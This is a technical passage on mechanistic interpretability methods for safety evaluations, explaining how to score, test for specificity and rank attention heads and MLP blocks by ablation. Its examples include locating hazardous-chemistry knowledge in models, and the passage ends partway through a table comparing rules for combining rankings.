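Testing groups one by one leaves the evaluator to work out which members were responsible. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with regression. They ablate a random subset of components, record the result, and repeat the process many times. Let $z_j$ be 1 when component $j$ is intact and 0 when it is ablated. They then find the values of $b$ and $w_j$ that best fit

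$$M(z) \approx b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

The coefficient $w_j$ is the component's score. It estimates how much the component adds to the metric, averaged over many combinations of other ablated components.

In an image classifier with 22,720 components, the scores predicted the effect of ablating a new random 5% of the components with an average correlation of 0.65. Adding up scores from single ablations gave 0.34, the best of the alternatives. Two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations in all three image models in the study. Shah and colleagues also report predictive scores for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

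The test favours regression because it scores predictions about the same kind of joint ablation that produced the data. Single ablation still gives the exact effect of ablating one component at a time. But the comparison shows that single-component scores can poorly predict the effect of ablating several components together.

The method assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true of backups. The pair of heads from the earlier example shows what happens to the scores. Suppose each run ablates every component independently with probability $p$, and either head is enough for a correct answer. When A is intact, the model always succeeds. When A is ablated, it succeeds only if B is intact, which has probability $1-p$. The fitted score for A is the difference:

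$$w_A = 1 - (1-p) = p$$

With 5% of components ablated, each backup scores only 0.05, but ablating both lowers performance by 1. If both heads were needed, each would score 0.95. Regression therefore detects the backups, which single ablation misses completely, but still ranks them far below heads that have no backup. Sampling noise can also easily hide their small scores.

Raising $p$ to 0.5 would give both types of head a score of 0.5. But it would also disable half the model in every run, and we can learn little about any component from a model that has stopped working. Even 5% may be too much for some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it means ablating about 53 of the 1,056 components at once, and zeroing just five random heads lowered that model's score on school-level math problems by about 6 points.

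Shah and colleagues used 50,000 to 200,000 ablation runs in their three main experiments, or from 2.4 runs per component for the largest model to 22 for the smallest. They used the same procedure for every image but fitted separate scores for each. To estimate an average score over a prompt set, Kramár and colleagues draw a new prompt pair with each random subset, so the number of runs need not grow with the number of prompts. At Shah and colleagues' ratios, 1,056 components would take about 2,500 to 23,000 runs, although variation between prompts could require more.

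Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets to check for components that gradient estimates have missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates, ablate random subsets of the rest, and calculate an upper limit on the effect any single remaining component is likely to have. This limit can show whether it is safe to stop verifying. But it also assumes that effects roughly add up, and it applies to components one at a time, so two components that back each other up could still go unnoticed.

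The evaluator can look for such pairs by ablating all the low-scoring components at once. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order from the lowest score, 10% at a time, and average accuracy barely changed until about 70% were gone. The low-scoring heads were therefore mostly dispensable on the tasks tested, even as a group. If accuracy falls sharply, the evaluator can split the group in half, ablate each half separately, and split again any half that causes the fall. If neither half causes it alone, components in one half may be backing up those in the other.

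## Checking that a high-scoring component is specific to the capability

A component can score high on the target set because the model depends on it for almost everything. This seems to be true of the second-layer head in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered for both mathematics and code. To find components specific to the capability, an evaluator has to measure how the same ablations affect the model on other prompts.

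### Why some components matter for every task

Some components are needed for every prompt. An early MLP block may convert tokens into a form that all later layers rely on, and another component may supply a near-constant value, like $A$ in the toy model. Ablating either one hurts performance on nearly any task.

Other components contribute to several unrelated tasks. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks can use different features inside the same head or block. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 neurons. A few might matter for chemistry and a few others for grammar. Ablating the whole block removes them all, so the block would correctly score high on both tasks.

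In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) object to component-level analysis on these grounds and add the reverse problem, that many components may contribute to a single capability. If a capability is spread across a whole model, the components specific to it might all score low, while the few high scores go to general-purpose components.

### Measuring specificity

Specificity is a component's importance score on the target set minus its mean score on the control sets. For a component $S$, a target set $T$ and control sets $C_1, \dots, C_m$, it is

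$$\mathrm{Spec}(S) = s(S,T) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(S,C_i)$$

Suppose that ablating three components lowers a model's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points. (For plain text, accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.)

| Ablated | Hazardous chemistry | Harmless chemistry | General reasoning | Plain text | Specificity | Target drop minus largest control drop |
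|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 40 | 38 | 41 | 35 | 2 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Head 3 | 30 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 26 |

Block 1 has the highest importance score and almost no specificity. Head 2 supports chemistry in general, but its specificity looks fairly high because it is calculated from the mean across three control sets, two of which have little to do with chemistry. Adding a fourth control set on which head 2 scores zero would raise its specificity to 22.5 without any change in the head.

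*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), which tests claims about what attention heads do, subtracts the largest control drop instead of the mean. This catches head 2. But if an evaluator uses many small control sets, the largest drop will partly reflect noise, so it makes sense to report the drop on every set alongside the mean or the maximum.

Measuring importance by accuracy can also make a component look specific when the model has less accuracy to lose on the control set. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 85% to 55% on the target set and from 45% to 35% on a control set, and both sets have four answer options, so chance is 25%. The drops are 30 and 10 points, which gives a specificity of 20 points. But the intact model was 60 points above chance on the target set and 20 points above chance on the control set, so it lost half of its margin on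 each. Dividing each drop by the intact model's margin over chance removes this effect.

### Choosing the control sets

A control set cancels out whatever it has in common with the target set. For a test of hazardous chemistry, three kinds of control are useful:

- Harmless questions from the same science, in the same four-option format. These cancel the machinery for reading the question, choosing a letter and recalling ordinary chemistry.
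- General reasoning problems, such as logic puzzles or school-level mathematics. These cancel components that help the model combine several facts.
- Plain text, such as encyclopedia articles. A large drop here suggests that the ablation has disrupted the model as a whole.

*SCALPEL* uses a similar range of controls. Fu and colleagues test a modified model on about 50 questions from each of 24 tasks, including translation, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning. They also measure how well it predicts ordinary text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

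The harmless questions should be about as difficult as the hazardous ones. If they are much easier, the model may still answer them correctly even when ablating the component has made it worse at harmless chemistry. The component will then wrongly appear specific to hazardous chemistry. Measuring the drop in logit difference as well as accuracy helps detect this damage.

A control set can also be too close to the target. Questions about the safe storage of toxic industrial chemicals may call on some of the same facts as questions about weapons, so a component that helps recall those facts would score high on both. Control sets at several distances from the target can show where the drop in performance disappears. Ablating head 2 lowers performance on harmless chemistry but not on general reasoning, which suggests that the head serves chemistry in general.

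Mean ablation can also make a component look more specific than it is. Replacing the component's output with its average over harmless chemistry questions can reveal signals specific to the hazardous ones, but this replacement also fits the harmless questions better. Performance on the harmless questions may therefore drop only slightly, even if the model needs the component for both sets. Before calling the component specific, an evaluator should repeat the comparison with zero ablation or with an average over a third set, such as plain text.

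### Drawing matched random sets

Some tasks are fragile and suffer whichever components the evaluator ablates. If a typical group of five heads lowers accuracy by 20 points on the target set and 5 on the controls, an arbitrary group will have a specificity of 15. Comparing a selected group with random ones corrects for this:

1. Count the heads and MLP blocks in the selected group.
2. Draw the same number of each at random from the components outside the group.
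3. Ablate the random set with the same corruption, and measure its effect on the target and control sets.
4. Repeat with new draws, and compare the selected group's importance and specificity with the distribution from the random sets.

With 99 random sets, a selected group that beats them all is in the top 1% of the 100 groups tested.

Matching by type matters because ablating an MLP block usually does more damage than ablating a single head. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, so an unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of heads, and ablating it would probably do too little damage. Matching roughly by layer also seems sensible, since a change in an early layer affects everything after it.

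*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses sets matched by size and type in its measure of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with selected set ablated}}{\text{intact accuracy}}$$

This definition of necessity subtracts the damage done by ablating a random set, unlike the earlier definition from Barez and colleagues. If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 70% with a random set ablated and 30% with the selected set ablated, necessity is 0.5.

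Comparing against a random set of components matters most in small models. Removing a handful of random components substantially reduced the performance of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 272 heads and blocks. At the study's usual setting of 10%, ablating the selected components near the end of training did no more damage on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects than ablating a matched random set. Without the random set, the researchers could have mistaken the drop in performance for evidence that they had found the right components.

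To show that a component is specific to the capability, the evaluator needs the control prompts as well as the comparison with a random set, because general components such as block 1 would beat random sets on every task.

### Top-scoring components on six tasks

The same study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provides the most direct evidence on specificity. It covers five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, the questions about coloured objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

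For each task, the researchers scored every head and MLP block on 1,000 examples with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). A component joined the task's set if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They call this set a circuit, but it is essentially the top of a ranking, so the results apply directly to choosing components for an evaluation. They did the same for individual MLP neurons.

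They then zeroed each task's set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own set, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' sets. The gap compares different components on the same prompts. Specificity as defined above instead compares the effect of the same components across different prompts. If a task is fragile, it loses accuracy under every set, which raises specificity but leaves the gap near zero.

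The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Components and scoring method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For heads and blocks, ablating a task's own set did only slightly more damage than ablating the sets for other tasks. The 5.4-point gap under RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap ranged from −1.0 to 1.1.

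The components were still important. Ablating the sets chosen with EAP-IG reduced accuracy more than ablating matched random sets did, by an average of 56% of intact accuracy, compared with 11% for RelP. An evaluator who ran only the random comparison would have found strong evidence that the EAP-IG components mattered for a task, but would not have learned that they mattered about as much for the other tasks.

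Repeating the experiment with mean ablation changed little. For heads and blocks, the correlation between accuracy drops under zero ablation and mean ablation was 0.97 for each scoring method. For neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, and the gaps were somewhat larger under mean ablation.

Shared components explain much of the low specificity. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG sets for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the opening marker and only 10% to the body, so it probably carried little task-specific information. Another attended to whatever mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect-object task. The third divided its attention between the opening marker and the body, where it favoured the answer labels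 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers didn't analyse what the 14 MLP blocks did.

The two scoring methods also ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same example. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of components as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP sets for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the set more than changing the task did, so an evaluator should test specificity separately for each method's set.

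Some of the results reflect how many components the researchers removed at once. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG set for addition consisted of 24 of them. Ablating nearly every block would probably ruin any task, so it would be impossible to tell whether any one block was specific to addition. It also leaves only two blocks for a random set, which would need 24 to match fully by size and type. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the Llama and Qwen sets included many heads and their EAP-IG gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

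Smaller sets were sometimes more specific. When the researchers took the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, the set for addition was specific in most models. They also looked at components that were in the top 10% on every example of one task but not on every example of another. On average across models, ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy about as much on other tasks as on the task itself, or more.

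This last test changes the prompts and keeps the ablated set the same, so it comes closest to how an evaluator would measure specificity. It shows that heads and blocks can be specific, at least for addition, but an evaluator may have to remove the shared components to see that specificity. None of the six tasks involves open-ended answers or a long series of steps, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds in the much larger models that evaluators now test.

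### Agreement between corruptions

A component that scores high under several corruptions may still not be specific to the capability. In *Beyond Importance*, for example, the first MLP block in GPT-2 small came first for factual recall under zero, mean and swap replacement. *Beyond Importance* ranked 24 groups of components by the average squared change in logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the intact model's logit differences on the task.

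The same block ranked only ninth by an ordinary zero-ablation importance score. Squaring counts improvements as well as losses and gives more weight to a few large changes, which probably explains the difference. An evaluator comparing zero-ablation rankings from two studies should therefore check whether both used the same formula.

Ablating the block was at least as disruptive on the indirect-object task, where the model has to choose a name from the sentence, as on factual recall. Under zero ablation, the block's squared-change score was at least 0.12 on the indirect-object task and about 0.08 on factual recall. On a third task, continuing repeated sequences, swapping the block's activation moved the correct token from first place to 3,408th in one example. The researchers exclude the block from their interpretation of that task because the swap may have pushed the model outside its normal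 range.

Trying several corruptions tests whether a component's score depends on the replacement value. It doesn't show whether the component is specific to the capability, because the prompts all come from the same task.

The difference between the swap and zero scores can still give a clue about why a component matters. In the toy model, for components that simply add to the output, resampling gave a score of $2\sigma^2$ and zero ablation gave $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

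$$\sigma^2 - \mu^2$$

which is positive for a component whose contribution mostly varies between prompts and negative for one whose contribution is mostly constant. It is +9 for $B$ and −100 for $A$. *Beyond Importance* uses a similar difference to separate components that carry task-relevant content from those that the model needs in order to function.

For the first MLP block, the difference was +0.103 on factual recall and −0.122 on the indirect-object task. The block seems to carry information that varies between prompts in the first task and to act more like a constant in the second. Further swaps showed what kind of information it carries. The squared-change score was 0.214 when the replacement came from a prompt with a different subject and relation. Keeping the relation the same (for example, two prompts about citizenship) lowered the score to 0.081, while keeping the subject the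 same lowered it only to 0.172. A component can therefore carry information that matters for one task and still be essential for others.

### Ranking heads by specificity from the start

The sets for the six tasks came from rankings by importance, which tend to put general components near the top. Quirke ranked heads by specificity instead. The study covers 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and six types of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and simple facts. For each head and type of prompt, Quirke measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell when the head was zeroed, then subtracted the largest drop on any other type of prompt.

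In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, the top five heads together formed a cleanly specific set. Two more sets also damaged performance on other types of prompt, and three failed the test. This suggests that specific heads are fairly common, even if an importance ranking does not put them first. But choosing the most specific of about a thousand heads also favors heads that scored well by chance, so an evaluator should check the chosen heads on new prompts. The controls were all short questions and included no plain text.

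Knowing that a set of heads is specific to a capability reveals little about what each head does. For example, ablating one specific set of five heads in the Qwen model lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on the other types. The right answer's probability therefore fell to about 15% of its original value on clock times and stayed above 60% elsewhere. The leading head seemed to handle information from the prompt, because restoring its activation on the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

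Quirke then tested whether the head carried the requested operation. The test took the head's activation from a prompt that asked for times to be added and copied it into a prompt that asked for subtraction. If the head carried "add", this should have shifted the model towards the addition prompt's answer. That answer's log probability rose by 1.209, but copying the activation between prompts that asked for the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.338 in the equivalent measurement. The head therefore seemed to carry general context from its source prompt rather than anything specific to addition.

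Quirke ran the full test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations that involved a computation, and the heads did not transfer an operation cleanly in any of them. The method could detect some known examples of transferable information, but only under simpler conditions and in one of three small models trained for the purpose. Other components may therefore carry operations in a transferable form. A head specific to a capability is a good place for an evaluator to start looking, but it may only help the model recognise a type of question.

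### Choosing between heads, blocks and neurons

Scoring individual neurons can separate tasks that share an MLP block, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much larger specificity gaps this way. However, few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Neurons in a task's set made up a median of only 3.9% of an example's top-scoring neurons under EAP-IG and 4.5% under RelP. For heads and blocks, the corresponding figures were 88.6% and 78.4%.

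A list of recurring neurons can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer. On the indirect-object task, ablating the task's set of neurons left accuracy unchanged. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a model's activations using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Ablating 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top-scoring features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

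Each question in a test of hazardous knowledge may call on a different fact. The neurons that score highly across many questions could therefore be mostly those that handle the wording and answer format, while the neurons that help recall each fact score highly on only a few. Grouping questions by topic before looking for recurring neurons should help, as should comparing the results with those from harmless questions in the same format.

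The trade-off also held for sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent on most tasks, though the feature sets contained about a tenth as many units. An evaluator would also have to train the autoencoders if none existed for the model.

For a first pass, it seems best to rank heads and MLP blocks separately, because general blocks may take most of the top places in a single list, as they did in the Gemma models. The evaluator can then measure the specificity of the leading heads directly and use gradient estimates to break the leading blocks down into neurons.

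Fu and colleagues propose a different way to study a capability that is spread over many components. Instead of ablating a head or block, they train a small change to the weight matrices throughout Llama 3.2 1B. If a matrix is $W$, the modified model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices, $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the change can act, and $\alpha$ sets its size. They use $r = 2$, so the change to each matrix can affect only two directions. The training makes the right and wrong answers to target questions equally likely, while penalising changes to how the model processes ordinary text. They report that this removes the target capability while preserving other general abilities, and they use the size of the change in each layer to estimate how much that layer contributes.

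Unlike ablation of a whole head or block, the method can change part of a component without disabling the rest. But training can settle on any small change that makes wrong answers as likely as right ones, and the easiest such change may not be in the part of the model that normally produces the answer. A large change in a layer is therefore a reason to score its components by ablation, but does not by itself show that the layer stores the capability.

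### When to keep a shared component

Low specificity may mean that a capability depends on general skills. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the objection to its own results that models may learn operations they reuse across many tasks, and that this reuse could help them generalise. A model that can break into a computer network needs to read code, follow a plan and recover from errors, so it may have no component that serves only network attacks. An evaluator who discarded every shared component could miss most of what makes the capability possible.

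However, two tasks can depend on the same component without using it in the same way. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers have treated such overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, but addition and school science questions also shared many components in the later study, and it is hard to see what algorithm they would have in common. The case for a shared skill is stronger when related tasks depend on a component and unrelated tasks do not.

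An evaluator should therefore keep a component such as head 2, which matters for both hazardous and harmless chemistry but not for general reasoning or plain text. The evaluator should label it "chemistry in general" so that nobody later assumes it handles only weapons. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the same would apply to a head that matters for both finding flaws in code and ordinary programming.

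A general component may also be worth examining if matched prompts show that it carries information the capability needs. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small would be an example in a study of factual recall, because its activation affects which relation the model uses. It would still be a poor target for removal because it is important on other tasks.

The choice of components also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model needs components specific to that knowledge, so head 3 is the best candidate. An evaluator who wants to know what the capability depends on should keep head 2 as well. Ablating block 1 harms performance on plain text almost as much as on hazardous chemistry, so neither of them should select the whole block. It is still worth dividing into neurons before ruling it out, because a few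 neurons specific to hazardous chemistry could be hidden among thousands that the model needs for everything else.

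## Turning several rankings into a shortlist

An evaluator who tries more than one corruption and more than one metric ends up with several rankings of the same components. Before choosing a shortlist, the evaluator needs to know how closely the rankings agree and how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

Suppose an evaluator has narrowed a model down to six candidate attention heads and ranked them in three ways:

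| Ranking | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | h6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Resample ablation, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Resample ablation, accuracy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The top two rankings differ only in the corruption, which can matter because of spoofing. The bottom two differ only in the metric, which can matter because accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

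### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings over the whole list. If $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ components and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The two logit-difference rankings differ by one place on four heads, so their correlation is $1 - 24/210 = 0.886$. The correlation is 0.771 between the ranking from mean ablation scored by logit difference and the one from resample ablation scored by accuracy, and 0.486 between the two resampling rankings. In this example, changing the metric reorders the heads more than changing the corruption does.

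Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the top $k$ components in one ranking that are also in the top $k$ of the other:

$$O_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

The two logit-difference rankings have the same top three (h1, h2 and h3), so their overlap is 1. The accuracy ranking has h4 in place of h3, so its overlap with each of the others is 2/3. All three rankings put h1 and h2 in the top three, and the remaining place goes to h3 or h4 depending on the metric. With only six heads, an overlap of 2/3 is weak evidence of agreement, because two random orderings share at least two of their top three half the time. With 1,056 components, two random top tens would share only about 0.1 components on average.

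Spearman's correlation gives every rank equal weight, but a shortlist uses only the top ranks. Suppose two rankings of the 1,056 heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B are identical, except that the top ten in one have swapped places with the components ranked 101 to 110. The squared differences add up to $20 \times 100^2 = 200{,}000$, and the correlation is still 0.999, even though the two top tens share no components.

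Two rankings can also agree on the most important components but correlate weakly overall. If the top 156 components are in the same order in both rankings and the other 900 score so close to zero that their order is random, the correlation will be only about 0.38. An evaluator can therefore learn little about a shortlist from a correlation over the whole list. For example, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports average within-layer correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between a score for attention and the rise in prediction error after ablation. These correlations suggest that the score tracks ablation effects in general, but they don't show how many of the ten most important components it would find.

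Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed for comparing search results, is a compromise. It averages the overlap at every depth and gives more weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{\,k-1}\, O_k$$

Here $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the first few places. With $p = 0.5$, the three pairs of rankings score 0.86, 0.44 and 0.32, in the same order as the correlations above. The last two are low mainly because h1 and h2 have swapped places at the top or h3 has moved. If the evaluator will examine both h1 and h2 anyway, their order doesn't matter, and plain top-$k$ overlap is more useful. Rank-biased overlap is better when the evaluator will work down the list and may run out of time.

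Accuracy also produces ties. On 200 questions it can only change in steps of half a percentage point, so dozens of heads may have the same score. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that the way ties are handled can substantially change the overlap score. Sorting tied heads by their number in the model makes the rankings seem to agree more than they do, because every ranking then puts the same early heads first. For Spearman's correlation, the evaluator can avoid this by giving tied heads their average rank, and should then calculate it as an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

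### Putting an interval on each rank

A different sample of prompts would give somewhat different scores and perhaps a different order. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the prompts the evaluator already has:

1. Make a table of ablation scores, with a row for each of the $N$ prompts and a column for each component.
2. Draw $N$ rows at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.
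3. Average each column over the drawn rows and rank the components.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. A component's 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its ranks.

This requires no new model runs, but it leaves out some of the uncertainty because the reference prompts used for a mean ablation stay the same.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) explains that the intervals can be too narrow when components have similar scores. Suppose two heads are equally important, but by luck the first scores one standard error higher in the evaluator's sample. The bootstrap treats that gap as real and puts the first head ahead in about 84% of resamples, when the right figure is 50%. Over many samples, the figure for two tied heads is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so in one sample out of ten the bootstrap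 will put one of them ahead in more than 95% of resamples.

Components often have nearly equal scores. In *Thinking Sparks!*, for instance, mean ablation often barely separated groups of heads. Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer than $N$ prompts for each bootstrap sample, which widens the intervals, but the evaluator then has to choose how many to draw. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks at all when the differences are small.

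It is safer to put intervals on the differences between scores and work out the ranks from those. The evaluator makes the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% probability. If 4 of 1,056 components score clearly higher than a given head and 900 score clearly lower, the head's rank lies between 5 and 156. The software package *csranks* (2024) also produces a set intended to contain the true top $\tau$ items, which is close to what an evaluator wants from a shortlist. A component belongs in this set unless at least $\tau$ others score clearly higher.

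These intervals become less useful as the list grows. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranked commuting zones by social mobility. The intervals were narrow for the 50 most populous zones but much less informative when every zone was ranked. An evaluator might therefore choose 50 candidates using half of the prompts and rank only those on the other half, so that scores inflated by chance don't carry over into the ranking.

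Sample size can limit the ranking more than the choice of method does. Suppose that disabling one head costs the model 10% of its answers, disabling another costs it 6%, and the two heads affect different questions. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$N \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 - 0.04^2)}{0.04^2} \approx 777$$

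WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, and fewer remain after the evaluator removes those the model guessed. The evaluator could use accuracy on that test to identify the heads with very large effects, but not to reliably rank heads like these two.

### How stable the scores have proved

A quick way to measure noise is to split the prompts in half, rank the components on each half, and correlate the two rankings. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, did this for every head in three small models, with 64 documents in each half. The correlation was 0.795 in GPT-2, 0.531 in Pythia-410M and 0.419 in Pythia-160M. They treat a correlation of at least 0.6 as reliable and one below 0.3 as too noisy to interpret. They removed only one direction from each head's output, so whole-head ablation might give more stable rankings.

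Split-half correlations also help interpret disagreements between methods. If the logit-difference rankings from the two halves correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.486 between logit difference and accuracy is not evidence that the metrics measure different things. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should take the logit-difference ranking from one half and the accuracy ranking from the other. Otherwise both rankings come from the same prompts and share the same sampling noise.

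Most other recent work on stability studies circuits and scores the connections between components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half the mean. For a fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. With that much variation, averaging over 100 prompts gives a margin of error of about 10% for exact effects and 20% or more for gradient estimates. That is precise enough to identify a connection that matters far more than the rest, but not to rank connections with similar scores.

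The same study built circuits from 100 bootstrap resamples. The average overlap between two of them (connections in both divided by connections in either) was 0.561. Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 72% of their members. The study tentatively suggests a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which for such lists means sharing about 89%. An evaluator could apply the same test to a top-$k$ list, though nobody has established that 0.8 is the right threshold there.

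Even the sign of a score can change between samples. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task had both positive and negative scores across ten samples, as did 6.5% in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. Keeping only connections with consistent scores made the circuits better at capturing the model's performance in all six validation tests. However, their confidence interval divides by the square root of the number of resamples, so it narrows with more resampling even without new data. To represent sampling error, an evaluator should leave out that division.

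The evidence on wording is mixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by an average of 0.799, more than circuits from bootstrap resamples did. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap. These results don't directly conflict, because the second study compared circuits for single prompts and the first did not paraphrase its subject-verb prompts. If 200 prompts come from ten templates, an evaluator can allow for the effect of wording by resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts.

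Different lists of components can reflect the same underlying mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequency and running each extraction three times. The circuits differed, but connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most runs select. The drawback for a safety evaluator is that if two components can replace each other, a pruning method may keep one in some runs and the other in the rest, so a majority rule could drop either of them.

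Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, allow for a third decision. They delete each prompt with some probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run the selection on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component is in if it makes the list in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and out if it misses the list in more than $\tau$ of them. Otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, the "in" and "out" decisions would survive any change to as many as

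$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

prompts. If $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ are both 0.9, $r$ is 4, and each run on a set of 200 prompts uses only about 20 of them. Anani and colleagues leave undecided components out of the circuit, which makes it smaller. An evaluator worried about missing something should keep them as reserves.

### Deciding on the six heads

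Now suppose the control sets show that h1 is general-purpose, since ablating it does as much damage to plain text and harmless questions as to the target set. Taking it out of the rankings moves every other head up a place or leaves it where it was:

| Ranking without h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | h6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Resample ablation, logit difference | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
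| Resample ablation, accuracy | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without h1, the correlation between the two resampling rankings falls from 0.486 to 0.3, because h1 had supplied part of the agreement. General-purpose components will often add to the agreement between rankings, since most methods rank them high. Removing h1 also puts h5 in two of the top threes, whereas it was in none of them before.

If the other heads turn out to be reasonably specific, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

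- h1: label it as general-purpose and set it aside. It stays in the records because the capability does depend on it.
- h2: examine it first, since it is in the top two of every ranking.
- h3 and h4: put both on the shortlist. h3 may lower the model's confidence without changing many answers, while h4 may change answers that were already close. The individual prompt scores would show whether this is so.
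- h5: keep it in reserve and examine it if time allows.
- h6: leave it out, but include it when ablating all the low-scoring components together to look for backups.

The combination of mean ablation and accuracy is missing. The evaluator can calculate it from the existing mean-ablation runs to see whether h3 falls and h4 rises under mean ablation too.

### Rules for combining rankings

The decisions above came from looking at each head individually, which is impractical for a thousand components. A rule is faster, and choosing it before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from favouring components that fit a theory. These are the results of four common rules for a shortlist of three, with h1 already removed:

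| Rule | Heads chosen | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average rank | h2, h3, h4 | Misses a component that matters under only one method |
| Lowest worst rank | h2, then a tie between h3, h4 and h5 | One noisy or insensitive ranking can exclude a component |
| Lowest best rank | h2, h3, h4 | One noisy ranking can put an irrelevant component near the top |
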